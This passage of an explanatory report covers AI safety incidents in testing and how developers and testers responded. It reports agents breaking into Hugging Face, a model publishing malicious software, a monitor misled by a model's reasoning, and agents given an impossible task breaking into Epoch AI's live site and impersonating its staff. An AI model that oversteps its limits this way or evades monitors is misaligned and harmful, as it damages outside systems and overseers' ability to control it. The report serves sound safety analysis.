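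Most of the delay in Anthropic's cases came before anyone noticed the incidents. The company published its account six days after finding the three incidents, but the earliest of these had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January one for about seven. A reporting deadline like New York's would have barely changed these dates, because it starts only once the developer has reason to suspect an incident. US Representative Casar's office objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

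Anthropic's first search also missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. SC Media proposes a cheaper safeguard in which every test leaves a record of its version, its configuration and who approved it. A testing firm that discovered a fault could then tell each customer whether the fault had affected their results.

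### How testing changed

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, because OpenAI had improved its monitors by studying this one. The company also began rewarding models in training for reporting that a task is impossible or stopping safely, which addresses a cause of the attack more directly.

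OpenAI also set clearer rules on who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule dates from August. The training run stopped two and a half hours after the alert of 20 September, which is far longer than the rule allows if OpenAI classed that alert among the most severe.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on 16 September that OpenAI was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. With such a process, the people who handled the July repair might have learned of the May observations.

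Anthropic paused its outside security tests and restarted them with new rules for its partners. Tests should normally have no internet access, and partners should check this before each one. They should also confirm that every task has a solution, tell the model which systems are off limits, and have a monitor that can end the test. Anthropic also asks them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If such a claim is false, the model may treat the real systems it reaches as part of the simulation.

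Anthropic added tests based on the incidents to its pre-release testing. In a re-creation of the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

The newer models seem safer, but they took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. It also could not find a single root cause of the original behaviour, so it can't be sure that its training removed it. One of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

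ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the US government published in October for dealing with agents that break their limits in training or tests. They include notifying the government and confirming that the problem is contained before agents resume work. At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.

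Not every tester had learned the summer's lessons by October, when the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, tried to break into it and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice found their way back to the real one. Neely (2026) notes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that both organisations published accounts voluntarily, which he attributes to each knowing that the other would publish.

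At the end of August, Anthropic had warned against unsolvable tasks, but its rules apply only to the partners that test its models, and Trajectory may never have agreed to them. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for the whole evaluation industry: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.
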